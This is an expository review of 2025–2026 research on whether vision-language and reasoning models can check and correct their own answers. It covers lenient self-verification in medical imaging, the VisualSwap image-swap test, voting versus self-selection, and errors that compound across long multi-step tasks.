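That imbalance could simply mean the models accept answers too readily, so it also matters how many right answers they accepted. The values of T in this table are calculated from the balanced accuracy that Jin and colleagues report, which is the average of T and 1 − F.

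| Model | Wrong answers accepted (F) | Right answers accepted (T) | Odds ratio for accepting its own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46% | 64% | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 70% | 3.17 |
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 80% | 2.32 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77% | 83% | 8.53 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87% | 93% | 5.38 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 92% | 97% | 4.36 |

The models differ mostly in how often they approve answers, whether right or wrong. On average T is about 81% and F is 71%, so approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only about 1.15. In a sample of 6,000 answers from the same datasets, 41.2% were right at the start. Discarding the rejected answers would raise the share of right answers to between 44% and 45%, a verifier gain of about 3 points.

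An approval can mean little, even from Phi-4, the strictest of the six models. In a side experiment, the researchers took 255 cases in which Phi-4 had approved one answer but given a different one when it solved the question again, and they asked it to judge both answers. It accepted both in 187 cases. In 68 of the 255 cases, one answer was "yes" and the other "no", and Phi-4 accepted both in 63 of those. The rate would presumably be lower on other questions, because Phi-4 had already been inconsistent on these.

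### Leniency towards its own mistakes

To test whether models are especially lenient towards their own errors, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge all 20,394 wrong answers the six had given, without naming the model that wrote each one. This produced 122,364 judgments. Their statistical analysis accounted for some checkers being more lenient than others, and for some models' mistakes being more convincing to all the checkers.

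The remaining effect is the odds ratio in the last column of the table. Suppose a checker would accept a certain wrong answer half the time if another model had written it. If the checker had written that answer itself, it would accept it 70% of the time with an odds ratio of 2.32, and 90% of the time with an odds ratio of 8.53. All six ratios were clearly above 1, so a false acceptance rate measured on other models' mistakes would overstate how well these models check their own answers.

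Jin and colleagues tested whether models favour their own answers equally when right and when wrong, using 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, the extra acceptance a model gave its own answers was 7.1 percentage points larger for wrong answers than for right ones (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). Gemma-4, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT account for that average. For the other three models, the difference was close to zero or negative, with wide margins of error. One of these, MedGemma, had the largest odds ratio but favoured its own right answers about as much as its wrong ones. A general preference for its own answers could explain its result, while Gemma-4, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT also seem especially likely to accept their own wrong answers. The researchers leave the cause open, but mention shared blind spots and answer style as possible causes.

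### Swapping the image and hiding the answer

If the checker barely uses the image, replacing the image should rarely change the verdict. Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar other image from the same dataset and question type, then asked the models for their verdicts again. The models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the right ones. So the image influenced the verdicts, but replacing it overturned approvals of right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. In a smaller sample in the appendix, the models still accepted 74.3% of the wrong answers and 79.6% of the right ones.

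The researchers acknowledge a weakness in this test. The most similar image may show the same finding, in which case an unchanged verdict is reasonable. They also tried showing the checker where to look, using 194 model-question pairs from a dataset whose images come with boxes around the relevant structures. Marking the box made the models accept fewer wrong answers (down 7.6 points) but also fewer right ones (down 6.4). Cropping the image to the box reduced acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. With so few images, the margins of error are wide, so the test could have missed a moderate benefit from marking.

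Seeing the proposed answer might also sway the checker, so Jin and colleagues asked each question again without showing it. When the first answer was wrong, the new one matched it or was compatible with it 79.0% of the time. The appendix examines a sample of 1,503 wrong answers. On the second attempt, the models repeated the error in 76% of cases, made a different or unclear error in 16%, and found the right answer in 8%.

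Some of this repetition may come from the test settings. In a related test on one dataset, the second attempt used the original prompt at temperature zero, which gives a model little room to answer differently. If the 79.0% comes from similar settings, it partly measures how repeatable the models' answers are. This is a bigger problem for a comparison in which a majority of nine repeated checks still accepted 76% of wrong answers, because all nine ran at temperature zero.

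Models of this size seem to struggle to use evidence as well as to find it. In another experiment, the researchers took 40 images, each with one boxed structure, and asked whether the box's centre was left or right of the image's midpoint, or above or below it. They proposed an answer, which was correct half the time, and asked five of the models to judge it. Without help, the models judged correctly in 48% of attempts. This rose to 57% when the researchers added the coordinate that settles the question, and fell to 44% when they added the other, irrelevant coordinate. Even with the deciding coordinate, and with unreadable replies excluded, only 60% of the verdicts were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

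### Five rounds of correction

Jin and colleagues also used the verdicts in a correction loop. After the model answered, its answer was judged in a fresh context. The model then received the verdict and explanation and was asked to look at the image again and correct its answer. After up to five rounds, average accuracy on the 6,000 answers had fallen from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but had been judged correct, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up right.

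In a separate run on two of the datasets, five of the six models lost accuracy when their self-checks were used in a loop. Qwen3-VL lost the most, 17.2 points. It is one of the stricter checkers in the table, but it also rejects about 30% of right answers, so many of those were sent back to it marked as incorrect. HuatuoGPT approves nearly every answer, so, as expected, its accuracy changed by only 0.3 points. A slightly stricter self-check can therefore lower accuracy more in a loop than one that rejects almost nothing.

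The wording of the loop may have added to the losses. Asking for "a corrected answer" presumes an error, much like the prompt that lowered GPT-3.5's scores in Huang and colleagues' experiments. When Jin and colleagues replaced the plain verdict with MirageCheck, a more targeted check they designed, accuracy stayed at 41.3%.

None of this transfers directly to large reasoning models looking at ordinary photographs. The audit capped replies at 512 tokens (fragments of text), with a retry at twice that length, which leaves little space for reasoning. Medical images also seem to be an unfavourable case, since five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on samples from medical benchmarks than on samples from general ones.

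### Choosing among readings of a diagram

In *Verification Mirage*, the checker saw one answer at a time. A model might spot a misreading more easily if it sees several of its answers side by side. *Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared letting a model choose among its own answers with majority voting, which takes the most common answer, on geometry diagrams and other visual problems. Five of the six models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which here rewards correct final answers. Such training can encourage models to reflect on their work, and researchers call remarks like "Wait, I made a mistake" "aha moments".

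Each model produced four answers to each of 754 geometry questions from the GeoQA dataset. For self-selection, the model picked one of its four answers, either with or without the diagram in view. The table gives accuracy in percent. The model generated the single answer without random sampling.

| Model | Single answer | Self-selection, image shown | Self-selection, image hidden | Majority vote |
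|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B (no reinforcement learning) | 13.8 | 16.3 | 15.6 | 16.0 |
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9 | 28.9 | 28.2 | 30.2 |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 44.2 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2 | 27.5 | 31.6 | 46.4 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3 | 44.3 | 46.2 | 52.1 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 61.9 |

Voting beat self-selection with the image for four of the six models. For the other two, self-selection led by 0.3 and 0.4 points, a difference of two or three questions. Self-selection also beat the single answer for three models.

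The sharpest fall in the table, from 44.2% to 27.5% for VLAA-Thinker-3B, probably has little to do with vision. Even picking one of the four answers at random should score about as well as a typical single answer. Wu and colleagues explain that the VLAA models tended to solve the problem again instead of choosing an answer as prompted, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they can recognise a misreading.

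The rest of the results support voting more strongly. On GeoQA with eight answers per question, voting won for all five models trained with reinforcement learning. It also won for all five on MathVista with both four and eight answers. MathVista is a set of 1,000 questions about charts, diagrams and photographs. With four answers, the margins there ranged from 0.4 points for VL-Rethinker-7B (75.4% against 75.0%) to 15.9 points for VLAA-Thinker-3B (66.2% against 50.3%).

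The tables from Wu and colleagues do not support, as a general statement, their further claim that the models choose better when they cannot see the image. They compared five models trained with reinforcement learning on two datasets, with two different numbers of answers to choose from. Across these twenty comparisons, hiding the image raised accuracy in ten, lowered it in nine and made no difference in one. On GeoQA with four answers, it helped only the two VLAA models. On MathVista with four answers, VLAA-Thinker-7B lost 7.3 points without the image, so it must have been getting useful information from the image. Still, access to the image improved selection much less than one would hope for questions about images.

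The conference abstract of *Aha Moment Revisited* adds that aha moments "do not yield consistent performance gains". To test this, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o flag answers in which a model backtracked or checked a step. For each model, they report the accuracy of the flagged answers under the method of producing answers that gave the highest figure. That accuracy was 3 to 5 points above the same method's overall GeoQA score for three models and below it for two. Even where accuracy was higher, the checking may not have been the cause, since a model may reflect more on some kinds of problem than on others.

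### Right answers from misread pictures

So far a right answer has counted as evidence that the model read the image correctly. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2026) tested that assumption on 150 IQ-style puzzles, most of which ask which figure completes a pattern. They added a simple question to each puzzle about what the picture shows, such as how many triangles it contains. Several models solved puzzles but failed the simple question about the same picture.

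They then read the worked answers of Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best model on these puzzles, and classified each error as visual, logical or arithmetic. Of its correct answers, 29.0% contained a visual misreading and only 54.8% had no errors. These percentages come from a small number of answers by one model released in 2024, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is now.

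A model can misread an image and still answer correctly, because the misread detail may not affect the solution or a second mistake may cancel the first. Multiple-choice options can also help. On a separate shape-counting task, GPT-4o scored 23.2% when it had to produce the number and 41.8% when it could choose from a list.

Such cases make self-checks harder to measure. Voting compares only final answers, so it cannot detect a misreading that leaves the answer unchanged. A checker that notices the misreading and rejects the answer has done what the user would want, but under the answer key this counts as wrongly rejecting a right answer, which lowers T. If the explanation will also be used, for example in a medical report, the score for the final answer is an incomplete measure of both the solver and the checker.

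Kanade and Ganu also built a larger test of basic visual skills. People scored 95.8% on it, while none of the eleven models averaged above 56% on either flat drawings or three-dimensional scenes. Asking models to reason step by step helped on tasks with pictures that are easy to describe in words, such as the positions of objects in a grid, but often hurt on tasks like completing a partial outline. A written self-check has the same problem if the model reasons from its own description of the picture, because the description may already contain the error.

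### Repeated attempts by current models

The models in these experiments are small or old, but two papers from the second half of 2026 report repeated attempts by frontier models at perception tasks. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models read images from working biology laboratories, such as gels, cell cultures and maps of DNA molecules. Specialists wrote 161 questions and kept only those on which independent experts agreed about the answer. Each model answered every question three times.

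OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest average accuracy, at 26.5%. No model got at least one of three answers right on more than about 40% of the questions, and none got all three right on as many as 17%. A perfect judge choosing among the three answers could therefore have added about 13 points to accuracy. A language model classified between 83% and 93% of each model's errors as mistakes in reading or interpreting the image, most commonly miscounting or mismeasuring.

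Lau and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Seven models gave enough low ratings to allow a comparison, and their answers rated 4 or 5 were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the rest. The ratings therefore gave some indication of which readings were wrong. But no model was right on more than 30% of its high-confidence answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash gave high ratings to over 96% of its answers.

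Many of the misreadings could be corrected using the same images. When Lau and colleagues let the models write code to crop, enlarge and measure the image, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 24.4% to about 65%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 40% to 49% depending on the software around it. One weaker model, GLM-4.6V, got worse. These runs used 10 to 432 times as many tokens as direct answers. The measurements also gave the models information that a second look alone would not.

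Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, examined why plain repetition helps so little. They asked GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 and other models to count or locate objects and to click on targets in screenshots. In their account of the errors, each real object has its own probability of being reported, and so does each spot that a model could mistake for an object. An object that the model reports only 10% of the time will be missing from all three reports with probability 0.9³, or 73%. Repetition can filter out false objects if they are scattered. If 80 possible false objects each appear 20% of the time, one report contains 16 of them on average, but only 80 × 0.2³, or 0.64, appear in all three reports.

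Combining repeated reports on the same image should then remove invented objects that do not recur, but do little about objects the model tends to overlook. The experimental results are largely consistent with this. On tasks where models mostly reported too many objects, keeping only the objects that appeared in all three reports significantly reduced errors in 9 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, and significantly increased them in none. When models counted objects in dense scenes, combining the results of three calls reduced the counting error by at most 23%.

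Selection loss occurs here too. Using the true answers to choose the best of three reports would have removed 45% of the errors in locating objects, but selection rules trained on labelled examples removed at most 16%. *Falcon Perception* (2026) describes a specialised model for finding objects in images. The model's scores rose by 5 to 11 points across the parts of one benchmark when it made eight attempts instead of two. The evaluation used the true answer to pick the best attempt, so this is a gain in coverage.

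When GPT-6.1 retried the screenshot targets it had missed, it hit 18% of them, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 hit 29% and Gemini 3.8 hit 37%. Disagreement between two clicks can also warn of a miss without an answer key. Comparing GPT-6.1's first click with a second click of its own flagged 17% of its misses. Comparing it with a cheaper model's click flagged 61%, but also raised more false alarms.

More varied candidates did not automatically lead to better final answers. On 600 screenshots, GPT-6.1 missed 82 targets when it clicked, zoomed in on that area and clicked again. A vote over three such attempts missed 76. A vote over one attempt by each of the three models missed 74. All three models had missed 43 of those targets, but for the other 31, at least one model had clicked the target and the vote chose a wrong click. When Gemini 3.8 instead scored the candidate clicks, and compared them where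 they disagreed, the total fell to 56 misses. A model's judgment of visual answers did beat voting here, though most of the candidates it judged came from other models.

Models sometimes read an image correctly and then state the wrong totals. In one of Shi and colleagues' scenes, GPT-6.1 listed the position and type of all 173 shapes correctly, then stated totals that added up to 188. It wrote a perfect list for 20 of the 50 dense scenes but gave wrong totals for 19 of those. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a perfect list for 39 scenes and gave wrong totals for all of them. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), researchers studied smaller models using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They concluded that the true count is often present early in processing even when the model states a different number.

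The models did not correct the contradiction between the list and the total, even though both appeared in the same response. A program can find it without an answer key by counting the entries in the list. Using the program's count instead of the stated total cut the counting error of GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 71% to 84% on the dense scenes. This substitution made little difference on aerial photographs and document pages, where the models left objects out of the lists.

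## When a model says it will look again, does it?

A reasoning model working on a question about a picture may write "let me check the figure again" and then carry on without using the picture. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, an ICML paper, by changing the picture just as the model wrote that it would check it.

### The VisualSwap test

In the VisualSwap test, the model first receives an image and a question, and writes out its reasoning and answer. The researchers then replace the image with a nearly identical one that has a different correct answer, and add a sentence to the end of the model's text beginning "Wait, let me check the figure again". The model continues writing from there. It processes the new image from scratch, so all that remains of the old one is what the model wrote about it.

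One question shows two parallel lines crossed by a third. In the first image, one angle is labeled 60°. The model correctly subtracts this from 180° to get 120°, halves that because another line bisects the angle, and answers 60°. In the second image, the label is 50°, so the angle to halve is 130° and the correct answer is 65°. After the first image is swapped for the second, the model keeps using 60° and gets the question wrong.

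The researchers built 800 such pairs, which they call VS-Bench. They took 200 questions from each of four benchmarks: MathVista, the geometry set MathVerse, the competition problems of MathVision, and MMMU-Pro, which covers professional subjects. The second image in each pair is the original from the source benchmark. To make the first, annotators chose a detail that would change the answer and edited it with Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro. Five volunteers examined 50 pairs each and found the important difference every time. They knew there was a difference to find, so the test shows that the changes are visible, but not that a person would notice an unannounced swap.

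The swap would be an unfair test if the second images were harder. But when the researchers asked about each image separately, with no earlier reasoning in view, a model's average accuracy on the two sets differed by only 0.1 to 6.3 percentage points. (Their table for this comparison seems to label the two images the wrong way round, judging by counts in an appendix, but the size of the gaps is the same either way.)

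### Reasoning versions lose more

Shi, Yang and colleagues tested 15 open models. Most come in an instruction-tuned version, trained to follow requests, and a reasoning version. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on the second image, first when the model sees only that image and then after the swap. The number in each Qwen name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Instruction-tuned, asked afresh | Instruction-tuned, after swap | Reasoning, asked afresh | Reasoning, after swap |
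|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1 | 46.6 | 76.0 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 70.5 | 49.6 | 81.1 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6 | 61.8 | 84.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.1 | 61.3 | 88.8 | 34.1 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B | 63.3 | 29.0 | 79.9 | 19.6 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 48.4 | 21.4 | 69.8 | 27.4 |

The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 88.8% to 34.1%. For the 32B model, the reasoning version lost 48.3 points and the instruction-tuned version lost 17.9. Shi, Yang and colleagues describe reasoning models as nearly three times as vulnerable, which is true of the three larger Qwen3-VL models. In the other comparisons, the reasoning version lost 1.1 to 1.8 times as much as the instruction-tuned version.

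Larger reasoning models did no better than smaller ones. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL models, the two largest scored higher after the swap, at about 61%, mainly because they were better at the questions to begin with. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* says in its lay summary that models "almost always failed to notice the swap", which is too strong for models that still answered three in five questions correctly.

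Most of the failures after the swap were on questions the model had first answered correctly. The 235B reasoning model answered 675 of the 800 questions correctly with the first image, then got 447 of those wrong after the swap. Of the 125 it had first answered incorrectly, it got 80 wrong again. The researchers read those 80 responses and found that 72 repeated the same mistake.

The failure also became more common as more of the earlier reasoning was kept. The 235B reasoning model's accuracy averaged 67.5% across the four benchmarks when the researchers kept only the first quarter of its text before swapping the image, and about 41% when they kept three-quarters.

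The added sentence is artificial, and it comes after the model has given its answer. To check whether this caused the failure, Shi, Yang and colleagues also swapped the image at points where a model had written its own reflective phrase. When a model had written no such phrase, they used the standard method. The 235B reasoning model scored 35.3%, about the same as before, while its instruction-tuned version fell from 61.3% to 53.1%. Rewording the added sentence made little difference. Across ten paraphrases, the reasoning model averaged 36.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points.

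Similarity between the images can't fully explain the result. In another control, the second image was unrelated to both the first image and the question, yet the 235B reasoning model noticed in only 35.6% of cases, as judged by a language model.

### When the user asks for the second look

The failure largely disappeared when the request came from a user. In this version, the researchers ended the model's first response but kept it in the conversation, swapped the image, and sent a new message: "Check the image again and re-examine." The 235B reasoning model's accuracy recovered to 85.4%, close to its original 88.8%. The 8B reasoning model recovered from 36.6% to 67.5%, compared with 76.0% when asked afresh. The instruction-tuned versions also recovered, but by less.

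So the models could read the second image even with all their old reasoning still in context. Shi, Yang and colleagues conclude that models have this ability but fail to use it while continuing their own text.

They also tested which part of the user's message mattered. An empty user message, with only the markers that separate turns, barely improved the 235B reasoning model's accuracy (37.9%). They then put a more alarming notice that verification was required because of an image mismatch inside the model's own response. Although this practically told the model what had happened, accuracy rose only to 47.8%. A string of random characters made every model's output collapse. Recovery seems to need both a new turn and a meaningful request. A model trained to follow instructions may treat a user's message as a new task, and its own sentence as part of a task it has nearly finished.

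The size of the recovery probably overstates how well the user's request would work in general. The image always changes in this test, so a correct answer to the first image is always wrong for the second, and a model is never penalized for abandoning it too readily. If the image stayed the same, the same request could also lead a model to abandon a right answer, as the review prompts did in Huang and colleagues' experiments on text.

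Shi, Yang and colleagues could not run the main test on closed models, because the providers do not let outsiders insert text into a model's response. They instead tried the user request on Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which scored 88.5% when asked afresh and 86.1% after the swap. But they gave Gemini the new image openly, in the second message, and could include only a summary of its earlier reasoning. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether Gemini looks again when its own reasoning, rather than a user, calls for it.

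### Attention to the image

A vision-language model receives a picture as a series of image tokens, one for each small patch. As the model writes, attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier token. Shi, Yang and colleagues added up the weights on the image tokens in several middle layers. In 100 cases, they compared these sums for the 100 tokens before the call to look again and the 100 tokens after it.

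In one layer of the 235B reasoning model, this score rose from 1.35 to 2.41 after the model's own sentence, and from 0.65 to 2.85 after the user's request. The researchers emphasise that the second rise is about twice as large, but that is partly because it started lower. The final levels are much closer, and in another layer they are practically identical, at 1.20 and 1.21. The model's own sentence did increase attention to the image, and the difference in final levels looks too small on its own to explain the gap between 34.1% and 85.4% accuracy.

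Changing the attention directly gives better evidence. When the researchers doubled the weights on image tokens while the 8B reasoning model continued its answer, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8%. This recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost in the swap, so weak attention to the image explains part of the loss for this model. Accuracy was higher, at 67.5%, with the user's request instead.

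Low attention to the image isn't always a fault. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, blocked a model's attention to the picture partway through its answer and measured the loss of accuracy. On simple counting scenes, blocking it after 32 tokens reduced accuracy about two-thirds as much as blocking it almost from the start, and blocking it after 64 tokens reduced accuracy only a little. When the researchers supplied the colours needed for the count as text, blocking didn't reduce accuracy at any point they tested. A model that has already written down the information it needs can answer from that text, but VisualSwap makes the text wrong.

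### What the models use instead of the image

Some later papers, including *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), cite the VisualSwap finding as established. Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested it more strictly in *Recompute or Reuse?*, using 16 models and the same 800 image pairs. For each model, they counted only the pairs on which it had answered correctly for both images when asked about them separately. Any failure after the swap was therefore on a question the model could answer.

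They confirmed the failure, but found that its size varied widely between models. After the swap, the share of answers right for the new image ranged from 22.6% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B to 88.0% for Google's Gemma-4-31B. Shi, Yang and colleagues had tested models from three developers but no Gemma model, and their results don't extend to all open models.

Fan and colleagues then removed different parts of the old reasoning to see which part misled the models. Removing the sentences that recorded observations and deductions from the old image raised the share of right answers by an average of 43.8 points more than removing the same amount of other text. Removing the stated final answer barely changed the models' preference between the old answer and the new one. This helps to interpret the earlier result about the amount of reasoning kept, because longer excerpts also contain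 more written evidence from the old image, and that evidence seems to matter much more than length.

The exact sizes of these effects are less certain. In the first test, the Qwen3-VL-8B reasoning model gave the old answer only 7.0% of the time, and about 70% of its answers matched neither image. But in the removal test, cutting the evidence lowered its rate of old answers by 84.7 points compared with cutting other text, so the rate must have been at least 84.7% when other text was cut. The two tests must have differed in some way that strongly affects this model's answers.

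A model could go back to its old answer even after correcting it. Fan and colleagues took cases in which a model had switched to the right answer, deleted the evidence for it from the new response, and let the model continue. The model did so 69.0% of the time. Models that had never seen the old reasoning gave the old answer 7.2% of the time after the same deletion.

Fan and colleagues also prevented the new reasoning from attending to the old. Across five Qwen models, this cut the rate of old answers from 39.2% to 3.7%, but raised the rate of right answers only from 35.3% to 53.6%. The models had solved all of these questions when asked afresh, so blocking the old text was not enough to restore their normal performance. A version that used only a prompt did not reliably improve the results.

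### Misreadings of an unchanged picture

Part of the failure may come from how unusual the test is. Nobody replaces the image in ordinary use, so a model can usually rely on what it has already written about it, and its training probably didn't prepare it for a swap.

In another way the test is easier than correcting a real misreading. The models usually answer the second image correctly if they look at it afresh, so actually looking again would be enough. After a real misreading, a second look may repeat the error, as it usually did in Jin and colleagues' medical audit. The recovery to 85.4% therefore can't be used to estimate how many misreadings a user could fix by asking for another look.

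The tendency for a model's text to outweigh the picture when the two conflict probably does carry over. *OPD-Aha* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this with real errors and no change of scene. A "teacher" model received a sharper view of the relevant part of a picture, along with the beginning of a wrong answer that a "student" model had written about the same picture. When the excerpt was short, the teacher gave the correct answer a higher probability than the student's wrong one. Once the excerpt reached around the midpoint of the response, the teacher gave the wrong answer the higher probability, despite its better view. This isn't quite self-correction, because the text came from another model, but the written error has a similar effect.

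The same researchers found that after they trained models to give more weight to the image, words like "wait" and "actually" were followed by less reliance on the earlier text and, after a short delay, more on the picture. *Reflect to Inform* (2026) also reports that attention to the image rose sharply during reflection in a model trained to re-examine it. *VisRef* (2026) used no training and instead put selected image tokens back into the reasoning of a model called SAIL-VL2. On MathVision, with the pictures unchanged, the model scored 5.4 points higher than when it reflected in text alone. Giving the model the image again can therefore prevent at least some ordinary errors that text-only reflection does not.

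### Seeing without looking

*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the computer-vision conference CVPR, also tested whether models' answers changed when the images were changed. The models answered each question afresh, with no earlier reasoning to mislead them, so the paper did not study reflection.

The main test used 300 yes/no questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a certain object appears in a picture. With a blank image, the models' accuracy fell to around chance, so they were using the picture. But two of the models lost only about 3% in accuracy when the researchers discarded three-quarters of the image tokens at random.

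A more specific test replaced the object in question with something unrelated, so that the correct answer changed from yes to no. The test used 117 edited pictures that had been checked by hand, according to the supplement to *Seeing without Looking*. The six models still answered yes in 27% to 63% of cases. One model continued to report a baseball glove after it had been replaced, probably because the rest of the scene made a glove seem likely.

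Lan and colleagues' result agrees with VisualSwap only in the general sense that models gave answers that the relevant detail of the picture contradicted. In VisualSwap, the misleading information came from the model's own text, and the same models did well when asked afresh. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, models made the error even when asked afresh. The questions may explain the difference, since a baseball scene makes a glove more likely, while nothing in a geometry diagram makes an angle of 60° more likely than one of 50°. Where the scene itself suggests the wrong answer, a user's request for a second look may not help much, because models made the error on the first look, with no earlier reasoning to mislead them.

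## Does a model recover from its own error in a long solution?

In the VisualSwap test, models kept reasoning from written observations that were no longer true. A long calculation depends even more on what the model has already written, because nearly every step uses an earlier result. An uncorrected error can therefore make every later result wrong.

Suppose each step is correct 99% of the time, and the final answer is correct only if every step is correct. Over 100 steps, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If a check corrects half of the errors, each step is correct 99.5% of the time, and the chance of a correct answer rises to 61%.

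This calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, that one error doesn't make another more likely, and that any uncorrected error makes the final answer wrong. It also assumes that the check never makes a correct step wrong. Correct steps outnumber errors by 99 to 1, so a check that spoiled one correct step in 200 would add about as many errors as it removed, and the chance of a correct answer would fall back to about 37%.

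*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) turns the same arithmetic into a formula for how long a task a model can finish. If each step is right with probability p, the chance of completing t steps without an error is pᵗ, which falls to a chosen level s after ln s / ln p steps. The chance of success drops to one half after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. A check that reliably repaired half of the errors would therefore roughly double the length of solution a model can complete. Sinha and colleagues present the formula as an illustration and then show by experiment that accuracy per step does not stay constant.

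### Errors that lead to more errors

The experiment tested how well models carry out a plan, called execution, separately from how well they devise one. Each model received a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

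Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, first did this without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A second measure was whether the model correctly updated its own previous total at each turn, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy on this measure also fell as the runs went on.

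Either the length of the conversation or the mistakes in it could explain the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and controlled the share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. But accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the history, an effect they call "self-conditioning". They suggest that models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

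Larger models handled long tasks better, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, and got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of failed runs from three benchmarks for AI agents, and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. They caution that it is hard to say objectively which steps in such runs are correct.

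If one error makes later errors more likely, correcting it early should also protect the later steps. The researchers tested this by telling the models, at every turn, to check their previous total and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. The Gemma3 models, which wrote out their reasoning in this test, improved in the early turns. But the checks used so much text that the models ran out of room sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply than without the checks. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 hardly improved. They often failed at the check, sometimes by making arithmetic errors in the recalculation.

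That is less surprising because the check repeats the original work, like recounting the birds in a photograph. Recalculating the total at turn 100 takes a hundred additions, so at 99% accuracy per addition the result would be right only 37% of the time. Recalculating it at every turn would take 5,050 additions over the whole run instead of 100.

### How reasoning models escape

The reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less inclined to continue whatever text they are given. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models started each turn with only the words and the answers. The researchers read the new reasoning and found that the models did not refer back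 to their earlier answers.

These models therefore seem to have avoided the errors by ignoring them, without detecting or repairing them. Similarly, Gemma3-12B, which wasn't trained to reason, kept going for longer when it could see only the most recent turns. Ignoring earlier turns works for a running total because the next step needs only the latest value, but a proof may depend on a result from fifty lines earlier, which the model can't safely discard.

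The experiment also does not show what happens within a single chain of reasoning, where the earlier text remains in the context. Writing out steps did not by itself prevent self-conditioning in the Gemma3 models when the history contained faulty worked steps. In VisualSwap, reasoning models relied on their earlier text even more than instruction-tuned models did.

Reasoning greatly extended what models could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that a model could add up in a single answer at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and other large models answering without reasoning managed at most six. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent and never corrected, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in every 9,750 steps. A model that made more errors but corrected most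 of them could get the same score, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5 makes few errors or corrects most of the ones it makes.

The researchers had Gemma3-12B answer each turn several times without reasoning and kept the most common total. Together, these answers used as much text as one reasoned answer. Voting improved accuracy only slightly, so it was a poor substitute for reasoning here.

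Errors can still build up in reasoning models as the chain gets longer. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tests models on chains of equivalences, in which A matches B, B matches C, and so on. DeepSeek-R1's error rate rose from about 0.04% at a depth of three links to 0.78% at seven. That is almost a twentyfold increase, whereas a constant chance of error per link would have little more than doubled the rate. Some of the increase may come from having to find the right links among many statements, which the running-total task does not require. DeepSeek-V3.2, tested as a non-reasoning model, was wrong about 4% of the time with one link and 58% with two.

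### A few hard steps

An average accuracy per step can also hide one step that the model almost always gets wrong. Suppose a model always fails one step of a 195-step task and always gets the others right. It never completes the task, but its average accuracy is 99.5%, for which the simple formula predicts success 37% of the time.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found something similar with a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. The player starts with a row of n pieces of one colour and n of another, and must swap the two groups by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They explained the best strategy to the models and did not let them use code. To keep earlier mistakes out of the context, they called the model separately for each move and showed it only the current position.

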